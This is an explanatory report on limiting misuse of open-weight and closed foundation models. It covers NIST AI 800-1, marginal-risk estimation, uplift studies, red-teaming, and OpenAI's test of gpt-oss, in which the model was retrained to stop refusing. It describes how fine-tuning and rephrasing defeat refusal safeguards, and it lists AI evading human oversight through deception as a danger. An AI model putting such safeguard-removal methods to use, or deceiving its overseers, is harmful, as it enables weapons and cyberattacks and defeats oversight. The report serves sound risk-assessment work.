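# Limiting the misuse of open-weight and closed dual-use foundation models

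## What dual-use foundation models are and what publishing their weights changes

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on a very large and varied body of data, and that people can then use for many tasks. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One model can explain a chemistry paper, write software and translate a letter. Governments worry about misuse because of this breadth. A model that helps a student understand how viruses spread may also help someone who wants to spread one. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its first guidelines on the subject in July 2024, it explained that these models are called "dual-use" because they have the potential for both benefit and harm.

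A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. They start out more or less random. During training, a program repeatedly gives the model text with the next word missing, compares the model's guess with the real word, and adjusts the weights to make later guesses slightly better. Engineers call this self-supervision because the text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it by hand. After training, the weights hold what the model has learned. Although producing them takes an enormous amount of computing, they can be copied like any other file. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive.

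People can also train a finished model further on new data, which is called fine-tuning. This usually takes far less data and computing than the original training. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts so that it drafts them better. Developers use the same kind of training to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who has the weights can use it to undo the refusals.

### The official definition

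The usual definition of a dual-use foundation model comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels. The definition survives in NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). Under it, such a model learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision, has at least tens of billions of parameters (in practice, weights) and applies across a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well, or "could be easily modified" to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples of the danger:

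- making it much easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks on many kinds of target, by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

Because the definition covers models that could easily be modified, it includes a model that behaves harmlessly as released but that a little fine-tuning would make dangerous. NIST notes that a model also meets the definition even if users receive it with safeguards that try to block dangerous uses. A developer therefore cannot take a chatbot out of the category by training it to refuse, since the definition depends on the model's underlying abilities.

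The size threshold is the weakest part of the definition. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications, conceded in *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that many capable open models have fewer than 10 billion parameters and so fall outside the definition. It added that newer small models can match older, larger ones. A fixed threshold therefore excludes increasingly capable models as training methods improve.

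NIST's guidelines are narrower than the definition. They address misuse risk, which combines the probability that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm with the size of that harm. They exclude accidents and smaller specialised models, although NIST acknowledges that people can misuse many of those models too. The order's third danger, a model escaping human control, fits poorly within this scope because it requires no malicious user. NIST's misuse scenarios include weapons, cyberattacks, and the generation of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images of real people.

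### From closed to open source

A developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls. Other people use the model through an app or through an API, which lets their own programs send requests and receive answers. The developer can admit only a small group of vetted users or open the service to everyone. It can also let customers fine-tune a copy through the API without giving them the weights. NIST warns that such fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, since customers may train the copy on data about dangerous tasks or make it refuse less often.

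An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, modify and fine-tune. Companies often call such models "open source", which overstates what they have released. In science and software, open source means that outsiders can see and build on the code, data and methods. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has issued a similar one for AI. Özcan and colleagues point out that many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code. Without those, nobody outside the company can reproduce the model from scratch.

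The missing parts matter much less for misuse, because a person who wants to repurpose a model needs the weights and enough hardware to run them, and has little use for the original training data. Licences create further degrees of openness, since a developer can publish weights and forbid certain uses, but a licence may not prevent those uses in practice. Meta's licence for its open-weight models ruled out military use, yet Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted the models anyway. They conclude that technical access to the weights should concern governments more than the legal terms do. This seems right for malicious users, who have the least reason to comply with a licence.

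### What the developer gives up

Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the developer, or a partner such as a cloud company, controls. That gives the developer four powers:

- It can see how people use the model, for instance by running automatic classifiers over the requests and passing suspicious ones to human reviewers.
- It can refuse a request, or suspend the user who keeps making it.
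- It can change the safeguards overnight, for every user at once, when someone finds a way around them.
- It can withdraw the model, or go back to an earlier version, if the model turns out to be more dangerous than tests suggested.

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own machine, where the developer cannot see how it is used and has no account to suspend. If the developer releases a corrected version, users can keep the old one. Deleting the original files achieves little once others have copied them, because those people can keep sharing their copies. NIST describes the options for rolling back a widely available model, or for preventing its further sharing and modification, as "severely limited".

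Publishing a model's weights removes some safeguards and exposes others to tampering. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by Isabella Duan and colleagues, separates interventions in the model (filtering the training data and further training after that) from interventions in its deployment (monitoring and access control). Deployment safeguards stay on the developer's servers when the weights are published. Safeguards in the model are published with the weights, but users can alter them at little cost by fine-tuning the model on new data. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

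Developers of closed models have incomplete control over how their models are used, and developers that publish weights retain some. NIST observes that models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply if the user rephrases them, and this applies to closed models too. If someone steals a closed model's weights, its developer is in much the same position as one that published them. A company that offers an open-weight model as an online service has all four powers over its own customers, but a customer it blocks can go to a different host or download the weights, so these powers do little to prevent misuse outside its own service. A developer that has published weights can still collect reports of misuse and ask the websites that host models to act against versions built for abuse.

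### What everyone else gains

Publishing a model's weights has large benefits, and most of them have the same causes as the developer's loss of control. If requests never leave the user's machine, the developer cannot use them to identify someone planning a poisoning. For the same reason, a hospital can run the model on patient records without sending them to an outside company.

Independent study is probably the benefit that bears most directly on safety. A researcher with the weights can examine a model's internals, modify it, test it with its safeguards removed, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version, all without asking permission. Researchers who study closed models depend on the developer's goodwill. NIST recommends that developers promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or restrict their accounts, and that they consider giving vetted researchers access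 to versions with fewer safeguards.

Users can also fine-tune an open-weight model for a language or profession its developer never considered. NTIA expects the main social benefit to come from the wider range of builders: public bodies, nonprofits, academics and independent developers. Users also avoid depending on a single supplier, who might raise prices or retire the model. Running their own copy can be cheaper because there is no fee for each request, but they have to buy or rent the hardware, so a closed service may cost less for occasional use.

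The value of all this is hard to estimate. The model repository Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, and five of the ten most downloaded were general-purpose advanced models less than a year old, according to Özcan and colleagues. GitHub, a code-sharing platform, counted nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before. These figures show demand but don't measure benefit. Özcan and colleagues have to argue for economic value by analogy with open-source software and open science. They cite one estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs worldwide in the long run, and another that open science is worth €65–95 billion a year to the European Union. The analogy with software is loose because people who receive only a model's weights can't inspect and rebuild everything they use, as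 open-source programmers can.

### NIST AI 800-1

The most direct US guidance on managing these risks is NIST AI 800-1, which preserves the order's definition. Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines to help developers test their models by simulating attacks, including guidelines on assessing and managing the safety and security of dual-use foundation models. The US AI Safety Institute, then a new body within NIST, took on the work. In July 2024 it issued an initial draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), and more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented. In January 2025 the institute released a second draft under the same title, with changes meant to make it more useful to developers of open models, and took comments until 15 March, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing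 Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

The guidelines are voluntary. They apply to marginal risk, the misuse risk that a model adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. NIST sets seven objectives and suggests practices for reaching each one, along with records that would show whether a developer had followed them. Developers may substitute other practices, and NIST cautions that even full adoption cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse a model. In the 2025 draft the objectives are:

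1. Identify potential misuse risk, before developing the model.
2. Plan to manage misuse risk.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary.
4. Measure the misuse risk that comes with deployment.
5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployment.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse.
7. Disclose how the organisation manages misuse risk.

AI 800-1 was still a draft in early December 2026, and NIST had not announced a replacement or withdrawal. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) web page, last updated in January 2025, lists it as a second public draft. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker, which includes *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, has listed the consultation as "processing" since it closed in March 2025.

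The institute has since changed its name twice. In 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Terrill reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) that the federal government later adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The centre's page is now headed NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. On that page the centre promises guidelines, voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", but does not mention AI 800-1.

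Its recent work is mostly in evaluation. During 2026 CAISI assessed two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and NIST published a later report in the same series, AI 800-4, which draws on practitioner workshops and a literature review. On 24 November the centre opened a consultation on another draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments due by 22 February 2027. "Uplift" usually means how much a system adds to what people can do, so the new draft overlaps at most with the measurement part of AI 800-1. It is unclear whether NIST intends the new draft to replace that part. The lack of a final AI 800-1 changes little in law for developers, since a final version would not have bound them either.

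In its 2025 draft, NIST mainly addresses the company that first develops a model, but it also assigns roles to eight other groups, from cloud providers and hosting platforms to ordinary users. Publishing the weights shifts much of the later work from the developer to those groups and leaves some of it with nobody to do it. The table divides the objectives by type of release based on the roles NIST assigns and the safeguards it lists, though NIST does not make this division itself.

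| Objective | Who can act when the model is closed | Who can act when the model is open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify risk | The developer, with any experts it consults | The developer before release; outside researchers can add risks they find in the published model |
| 2. Plan | The developer, which can revise the plan for as long as it runs the model | The developer, mainly before release; afterwards each company that adapts or deploys the model plans for its own version |
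| 3. Protect access | The developer and its cloud provider | The same two, but only until publication |
| 4. Measure risk | The developer, and outside evaluators to whom it gives access | The developer before release; afterwards anyone with the skill and the hardware |
| 5. Mitigate risk | The developer, both in the weights and in the service around them; companies that build applications can add safeguards | The developer, in the weights and in the choice of when to release; companies that deploy the model can add safeguards to their own services |
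| 6. Monitor and respond | The developer, its cloud partners and application companies; users can report misuse | Hosting platforms and companies that run the model as a service; the developer only through reports and its own service; nobody directly on private machines |
| 7. Disclose | The developer, which alone sees most of the evidence | The developer for its own tests and decisions; adapters, hosts and independent researchers for what they find |

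## Estimating how much risk a model adds

A developer that follows NIST AI 800-1 starts estimating risk before it trains the model. The document's first two objectives amount to four steps: predict what the model will be able to do, describe who might misuse it and how, estimate how likely and how harmful that misuse would be, and plan a mitigation for each dangerous ability.

### Predicting abilities from earlier models

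Before a model is built, NIST suggests that its developer start estimating its risk from proxy models, which are deployed models that probably have similar abilities. The best proxies are models that many people use and study. The developer collects evidence on how often people misuse them, how useful they are for harmful tasks in practice, and how well their safeguards hold. It then records how it expects the new model to differ and how uncertain that forecast is. If the new model might need stronger protection, NIST advises testing it more often during development and planning extra mitigations.

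Proxies can also make expensive tests unnecessary later. In NIST's example, laboratory experiments have already shown that model A helps people synthesise viruses. The developer of model B finds that B does much worse than A on written questions about laboratory troubleshooting, and concludes without running a laboratory experiment that B's risk is manageable. This works only if scores on the written questions track how much a model helps people in the laboratory. Even then, B could be much weaker than A and still be dangerous. It would be better evidence if B scored below a model that experiments had found harmless.

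Proxies are harder to interpret when the new model will be open-weight. A closed proxy's record of misuse reflects the monitoring and blocking around it, which the new model will lack. An open-weight proxy is a closer match, but much of its use happens on private machines, so its record is incomplete. In both cases, a small number of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety.

Closed models can still give early warning of what open models will be able to do. NTIA expects open models to match the abilities of leading closed ones within months or years, and suggests using assessments of closed models as "leading indicators". Organisations that answered its 2024 consultation disagreed about how long this would take. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, argued that the gap was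 closing, because open models had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2 but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta thought nobody could give a general estimate.

### Writing a threat profile

A threat profile describes one way in which someone might misuse the model. NIST gives it four parts: the malicious task, the people who might attempt it, how they would use the model, and how harm would follow. The developer also breaks the task into steps and notes where the model would help, since help with one step achieves little if the person still cannot complete another. The table shows a hypothetical profile for extortion by cybercriminals.

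| Part of the profile | Example |
|---|---|
| Malicious task | Break into the networks of mid-sized companies and demand payment |
| Actor | A small criminal group that wants money, has little specialist skill and relies on tools it can buy |
| Chain of steps | Research targets, gain entry, reach valuable data, demand payment, launder the money |
| Use of the model | Mainly to research targets and write convincing messages to their staff; some help with technical problems; little help with laundering |
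| Mechanism of harm | More companies lose money and working days, and their customers lose privacy |
| Existing alternatives | Commercial hacking tools, other AI models, hired specialists |
| Existing defences | Email filters, software updates, backups, police investigations |

The last two rows go beyond NIST's four parts, but the developer will need them to work out what its own model adds. One ability can also belong in several profiles. A state intelligence agency might use the same help to find weaknesses in software, but it already has skilled staff and would probably gain less than the criminals.

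For biological and chemical weapons, NIST suggests asking which barriers a model might lower. Some are technical, such as the practical skill that laboratory work demands. Others are operational, such as getting equipment and materials, which a model can give advice about but can't supply. Lack of motivation is also a barrier. Someone who thinks a weapon is too hard to make may never try, and sustained help from a model could make the job look manageable.

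Good profiles depend on knowledge that AI engineers often lack. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties group, made this point in its comments on the 2025 draft. It asked NIST to recommend independent experts, who have less stake in the result than employees, and to state that social scientists count as experts. Social scientists are better able to find out how criminals behave, or how people usually make and spread abusive images.

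### From likelihood and impact to a number

For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how large it would be. NIST recommends considering how many people might attempt the task, what motivates them, which physical obstacles they face and how well society can defend itself. Some of these estimates will rest on little evidence, since there have been few biological or chemical attacks. NIST therefore suggests structured expert panels using methods such as Delphi, in which experts make estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

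To find marginal risk, the developer compares two situations, one with the model and one without it. For a rare and severe event, NIST multiplies the impact by the increase in likelihood that the model causes. Adding up the results for all the threat profiles gives a total for the model:

**Marginal risk = Σᵢ (pᵢ − bᵢ) × Hᵢ**

Here *i* stands for each threat profile, *pᵢ* is the yearly probability of the harm if the developer releases the model, *bᵢ* is the baseline probability without it, and *Hᵢ* is the size of the harm. Suppose a model would raise the yearly probability of a $2 billion cyberattack from 1% to 1.5%. Its marginal risk from that profile is 0.005 × $2 billion, or $10 million a year. The formula assumes that the model makes the attack more likely but no worse. If the model also makes the attack worse, the developer has to subtract the old probability times the old harm from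 the new probability times the new harm. The sum also needs a common unit. NIST accepts that some harms, such as damage to national security, are hard to price, so a developer may end up with several totals that it can't combine.

Common crimes need a different calculation, because nobody can estimate the probability of each phishing email. NIST suggests starting from the harm a type of crime already causes and estimating how far the model would scale it up. A model could let each attacker attempt more attacks, make each attempt more likely to succeed, or let more people become attackers. In NIST's example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long as before, so the attacker can attempt 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If everything else stays the same, harm also rises by 25%, and that increase is the marginal risk. NIST warns that the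 real effect may be smaller if the extra targets are harder to break into, or larger if easier attacks attract more attackers.

In its comments on NIST's first draft, GovAI complained that NIST had not explained how to produce risk estimates, who should make them or how to combine them. The 2025 draft partly addresses this with expert panels and worked arithmetic, although NIST concedes that there is no consensus on the best method. GovAI also argued that risk estimates were too unreliable to be the basis for deciding whether to release a model. It preferred to use them to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require particular protections. A developer can test whether a model has an ability more reliably than it can estimate the probability of a disaster. GovAI's approach seems sensible, but it still requires risk estimates, because someone has to judge how dangerous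 each ability is when setting the threshold.

### Matching each danger to a mitigation

Under the second objective, the developer lists the mitigations that each dangerous ability would require and gives evidence that they would be adequate. It weighs their costs and benefits, and compares the risk with the amount it will accept. The plan also covers money, staff and time, and sets out what the developer will do if later tests show a mitigation is too weak.

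NIST sorts models' abilities in biology and chemistry by the balance between their good and bad uses. Summarising scientific literature has many legitimate uses, so a closed service might only check users' identities and monitor what they do. Help with laboratory work is valuable but could also enable serious harm, so it might justify checking that a user belongs to a recognised institution. Almost nobody has a good reason to ask how to evade the checks companies run on synthetic DNA orders, so the developer might block such requests for nearly everyone.

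These controls work only while the developer runs the service, so a plan for an open-weight model has to rely more on measures that take effect before publication or outside the model. For the extortion profile, the developer could first offer the model through an API, learn how people use it, and give security professionals time to fix the weaknesses the model finds. For biology, the developer could leave some dangerous material out of the training data and help DNA suppliers improve their screening. NIST points out that filtering has limits, because a model may infer some of the missing information, and someone who has the weights can train it on the missing data. NIST says it may be appropriate to delay development if no available safeguard is good enough.

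### A six-step framework for marginal risk

NIST's treatment of marginal risk draws on Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They adapted a method from computer security to the debate about open models, in which people often disagreed without noticing that they were making different comparisons. For any claimed danger, they recommend six steps:

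1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, both technical and legal.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk that open models add.
5. Assess how easily society could defend against the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The second and third steps give the formula's baseline probability *b*, and the fourth gives the change from it. The fifth step matters because *p* can fall again after a release if defenders adapt.

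Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two dangers and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk of the first, automated search for software vulnerabilities, to be low. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated this search with open models, and attackers already had tools for it. Defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. Keeping a model closed offered only a limited advantage, because searching for flaws is also ordinary security work and a developer can't easily tell malicious searches from legitimate ones. The judgement applies to the models of early 2024 and needs redoing for today's much stronger ones. It also depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and on more capable models not greatly changing the balance between attack and defence.

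The second danger was fake sexual images of real people. People had long made these with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women using older techniques. Open models made the problem considerably worse because users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then use the result on an ordinary laptop. Victims had already suffered harm in several documented incidents. The paper argued that it was too late to stop the spread of general image models, but that platforms could act against versions tailored to this abuse and against the images themselves.

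They also applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could still be right, but they couldn't show by themselves that open models had increased the risk. They acknowledge that the framework covers only dangers someone has already thought of, and that it can't settle whether to release a model because it doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits.

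### How NTIA used the idea

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the president that drew on 332 public comments, considered marginal benefits as well as marginal risks. NTIA defined these as the benefits and risks that widely available weights add "compared to those that come from non-open foundation models or from other technologies". The agency wanted to avoid restricting open models more tightly than other systems that pose a similar risk. It applied the test to public safety, geopolitics, wider effects on society, and competition and research. In the *Public Safety* chapter, for example, the concern is that open weights let a wider range of people, including malicious ones, use and extend a model's abilities.

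This comparison is narrower than the one a developer makes when deciding whether to build a model at all. On NTIA's test, publishing a model's weights adds no risk if a closed model would help an attacker equally, even if both are much more dangerous than a search engine. NTIA gave no numerical estimate, and called quantifying marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" even for someone who could perfectly predict what future models will do. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions on publishing weights at that time but did not rule them out for the future, so it recommended monitoring.

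### Ten releases and three baselines

The result of a marginal-risk calculation depends heavily on the baseline. In an example with invented numbers, a single threat profile would cause 1,000 units of harm, and the yearly probability of that harm is 1% in a world without advanced AI models. Developers have agreed not to publish any model that adds more than 10 units of expected harm a year.

Ten open-weight models are then released, each raising the probability by 0.8 percentage points above the level its predecessor made possible. Compared with its predecessor, each model adds 0.008 × 1,000 = 8 units, so each passes. But shortly before each open release, a new closed model comes out. Attackers can sometimes defeat its safeguards, so it has already raised the probability by 0.5 of those 0.8 points. Measured against all existing models, each open release therefore adds only 3 units.

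| Open release | Yearly probability of the harm afterwards | Units added to existing open models | Units added to all existing models | Units added to a world without such models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.8% | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Second | 2.6% | 8 | 3 | 16 |
| Fifth | 5.0% | 8 | 3 | 40 |
| Tenth | 9.0% | 8 | 3 | 80 |

After ten releases, the harm is nine times as likely as at the start. The expected harm has grown by 80 units, eight times the limit, even though every developer followed the rule. If they had used the world without such models as their baseline, the second release would have exceeded the limit.

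The fixed baseline also has a weakness, because it attributes all 80 units to the tenth developer. That developer could prevent at most 8 by keeping its model closed, since nobody can recall the nine earlier models. A developer can report the moving baselines to show the effect of one decision and the fixed baseline to show how much the total risk has grown, but a limit on total risk has to use the fixed baseline.

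The lowest figure, 3 units, also depends on assumptions that may fail. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions under which misuse risk would stay flat when a company weakens its safeguards to match a rival's. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The same conditions apply when a developer counts a closed model as part of the baseline for an open one. If most attackers don't know how to get past the closed model's safeguards, the open release adds closer to 8 units than 3.

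### The case for marginal risk and the case against

The best reason to use marginal risk is that it stops people from blaming a model for dangers that would exist without it. Kapoor and colleagues note that language models can provide accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but that the same information is on the internet. They cite two studies from 2024 in which access to a language model gave no significant advantage over internet access alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise says safety frameworks are most valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Assessing marginal risk also guards against complacency about closed models, since it requires evidence that their safeguards actually stop people.

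Having information is different from being able to use it. A search engine can return a laboratory protocol, but it can't look at a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. The risk a model adds should still be judged against existing tools, but by measuring what people achieve with each. This means that "this is already on the internet" is a poor argument on its own, and that findings about the models of 2024 don't carry over to newer ones.

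Drifting baselines are a more serious problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same pattern as the ten releases, in which each model looks safe as an increment while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues add that if companies measure themselves against competitors, the least careful one sets the standard for all. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Such comparisons can inform a decision about one model's safeguards, since costly safeguards sometimes achieve little when an attacker can use another model, but they don't show whether the total risk is acceptable. The paper on baselines recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the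 total risk before it becomes too high.

Critics also point to the lack of data. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and proprietary models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of their proposed criteria for evaluation, and most met none. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* shows that such comparisons are possible. Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, compared it with both open and closed models, and found it less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3. Williams and colleagues note that absolute risk is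 generally even harder to measure, so scarce data is a poor reason to prefer absolute estimates. Still, missing evidence of marginal risk should not be treated as evidence that the risk is small, and much of the dispute is about who should have to supply the evidence.

The most important objection for open weights is that a release can't be reversed. A comparison on the day of release treats a closed model and an open one alike if they give attackers the same help that day. Afterwards, only the closed model's developer can repair its safeguards or withdraw it, and people keep finding ways to make the open model more capable. In the worked example, if the closed developers fixed their safeguards after the tenth release, the probability of harm would stay at 9%, because attackers would still have the open model. Without that release, it would have fallen to 8.2%, so the tenth release would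 account for 8 units instead of the 3 estimated on the day.

A developer can address part of this by estimating risk over the years in which people are likely to use the model, including the improvements they are likely to make. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes fixed triggers for repeating the assessment, though once the weights are published, a repeat can change only the defences and the next release. In stricter comments on NIST's first draft, GovAI said developers should assess highly capable models more thoroughly before publishing their weights, and should not publish a model more capable than every existing one. NTIA noted that evidence strong enough to justify government restrictions might arrive only after someone had released the dangerous model. It also warned that banning releases would cut off much of the research that could produce such evidence.

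## Testing what a model could do in an attacker's hands

Once a model exists, its developer can check the earlier forecasts against measurements. NIST's fourth objective combines capability evaluations with red-teaming. Capability evaluations measure how well the model performs tasks that matter for misuse, while in red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers and try to get past the model's safeguards. NIST recommends testing during and after training, and again when the developer builds the model into a product.

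### Cheap tests before costly ones

Most testing starts with exercises that a computer can mark. A biology test might ask why a laboratory procedure failed. A cybersecurity test might be a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve hidden text. These tests cost little, so a developer can repeat them throughout training. NIST suggests using them to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since a model that fails easy exercises will probably fail the real task too. If the results are inconclusive or point to a risk, the developer moves on to slower, more precise tests.

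High scores need that follow-up because written questions cover only part of what an attacker has to do. NIST warns that benchmarks that are cheap to run may suggest dangers that more realistic tests do not confirm. A model may also score well because its training data contained the questions, so NIST asks developers to keep test questions out of the training data and to measure any overlap that remains.

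Low scores are reassuring only if the testers tried hard to raise them. The same model can do much better with a better prompt, software that lets it use tools (scaffolding), fine-tuning, or a larger computing budget. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study in which OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a person about 3.1 hours when it could process two million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. With ten million tokens, it could handle tasks that take 10.5 hours. NIST tells developers to get the best performance they can in testing, and to allow for the difference if an attacker could invest more than they did.

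### Comparing people with and without the model

An uplift study measures what people achieve with the model's help. Researchers recruit volunteers who resemble the actor in a threat profile, randomly divide them into two groups, and give both groups the same task and time limit. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use the model. The difference between their success rates is the uplift. It comes closer to marginal risk than a benchmark score does, because the group without the model provides a baseline.

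Such studies are expensive, partly because they need many participants. In a hypothetical study, 4 of 40 people succeed without the model and 10 of 40 succeed with it. The model appears to raise the success rate from 10% to 25%, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about −1 to +31 percentage points, so the model may have made no difference. With 160 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between about 7 and 23 points.

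Choosing a realistic task is also difficult. NIST points out that realistically imitating a malicious actor can be too dangerous or unethical, so researchers have to substitute a harmless task, such as growing a safe microbe instead of a dangerous one. Volunteers may also give up sooner than a committed attacker would. A null result from a short study of novices is therefore weak evidence about what a skilled group could do in a year.

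### Giving red teams an attacker's advantages

NIST recommends giving a red team a definite goal, a measure of success and an incentive to succeed. The developer should choose members for their expertise and their independence from the company. If the team works on a harmless substitute task, that task should be at least as easy as the real one, because the team might fail at a harder substitute even though an attacker could succeed at the real task.

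Few companies can give a red team the time and money of a state intelligence agency. NIST suggests making up for this by giving the team extra access to the model or dividing a hard task into smaller pieces. The team should also know at least as much about the system as an attacker would.

The developer also varies the team's access, from an ordinary API account to possession of the weights, to find the lowest level of access at which the team succeeds. If the team succeeds only when it has the weights, the developer may be able to offer the model safely through an API, but publishing the weights would give everyone the access the team needed.

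### Why an open-weight model needs a harsher test

People use a closed model with its refusals, filters and account checks in place, so the developer has to test it with those safeguards on to learn what an outside attacker could get from the service. Testing it with the safeguards off shows how much depends on them and what a thief could do with stolen weights.

Testing an open-weight model with its safeguards on reveals little about what a determined attacker could do with it, because the attacker can remove the safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that testing should cover a "reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". The attacker might train the model to stop refusing, or also train it to get better at the dangerous task.

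A released model's refusals can hide what it could do after retraining. On one set of questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, OpenAI's released open-weight model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers retrained it, it beat the approximate expert score of 20%. Measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests would have missed this ability, yet developers of other recent open-weight models had used that method to estimate possible harm, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

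### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers retrained a nearly finished version of the larger one to help with harmful tasks in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and who could collect specialised data but could not build such a model from scratch. They did not test whether the model could improve itself, because they thought that ability was far from a dangerous level.

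The team first trained the model until it almost never refused, with little loss of general ability. They then trained it further on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and on hacking tasks, with access to a computer terminal.

The researchers ran four biology tests of their own and four more with the non-profit SecureBio. For the one new test, scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, then introduced errors for the model to diagnose. The table compares the retrained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model whose refusals the team had also removed, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

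| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Open questions about making a biological weapon | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Diagnosing errors in the 52 unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
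| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About level | Three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |

The retrained model did well on written knowledge but was worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures, even though the team had trained it specifically for that. Much of its improvement came from no longer refusing requests and from browsing the web.

In cybersecurity, retraining hardly helped. The score on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps, every model failed completely unless the researchers gave it hints. Removing refusals could not improve performance because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing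 tools and abandoning promising approaches.

The team also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. That many attempts might be practical for an attacker using a private machine to search public code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

OpenAI used the results to judge whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the level that the company's safety framework calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded from the tests that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also considered whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open-weight model already scored at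 or near the level of gpt-oss. The researchers write that their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

The second question relies on the moving baseline discussed in the previous section, as the researchers acknowledge. The answer to the first question is therefore more useful, but comparing the model with o3 was a lenient test. OpenAI judged o3 to be below High, yet it was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A model that scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests may not have been far below the threshold.

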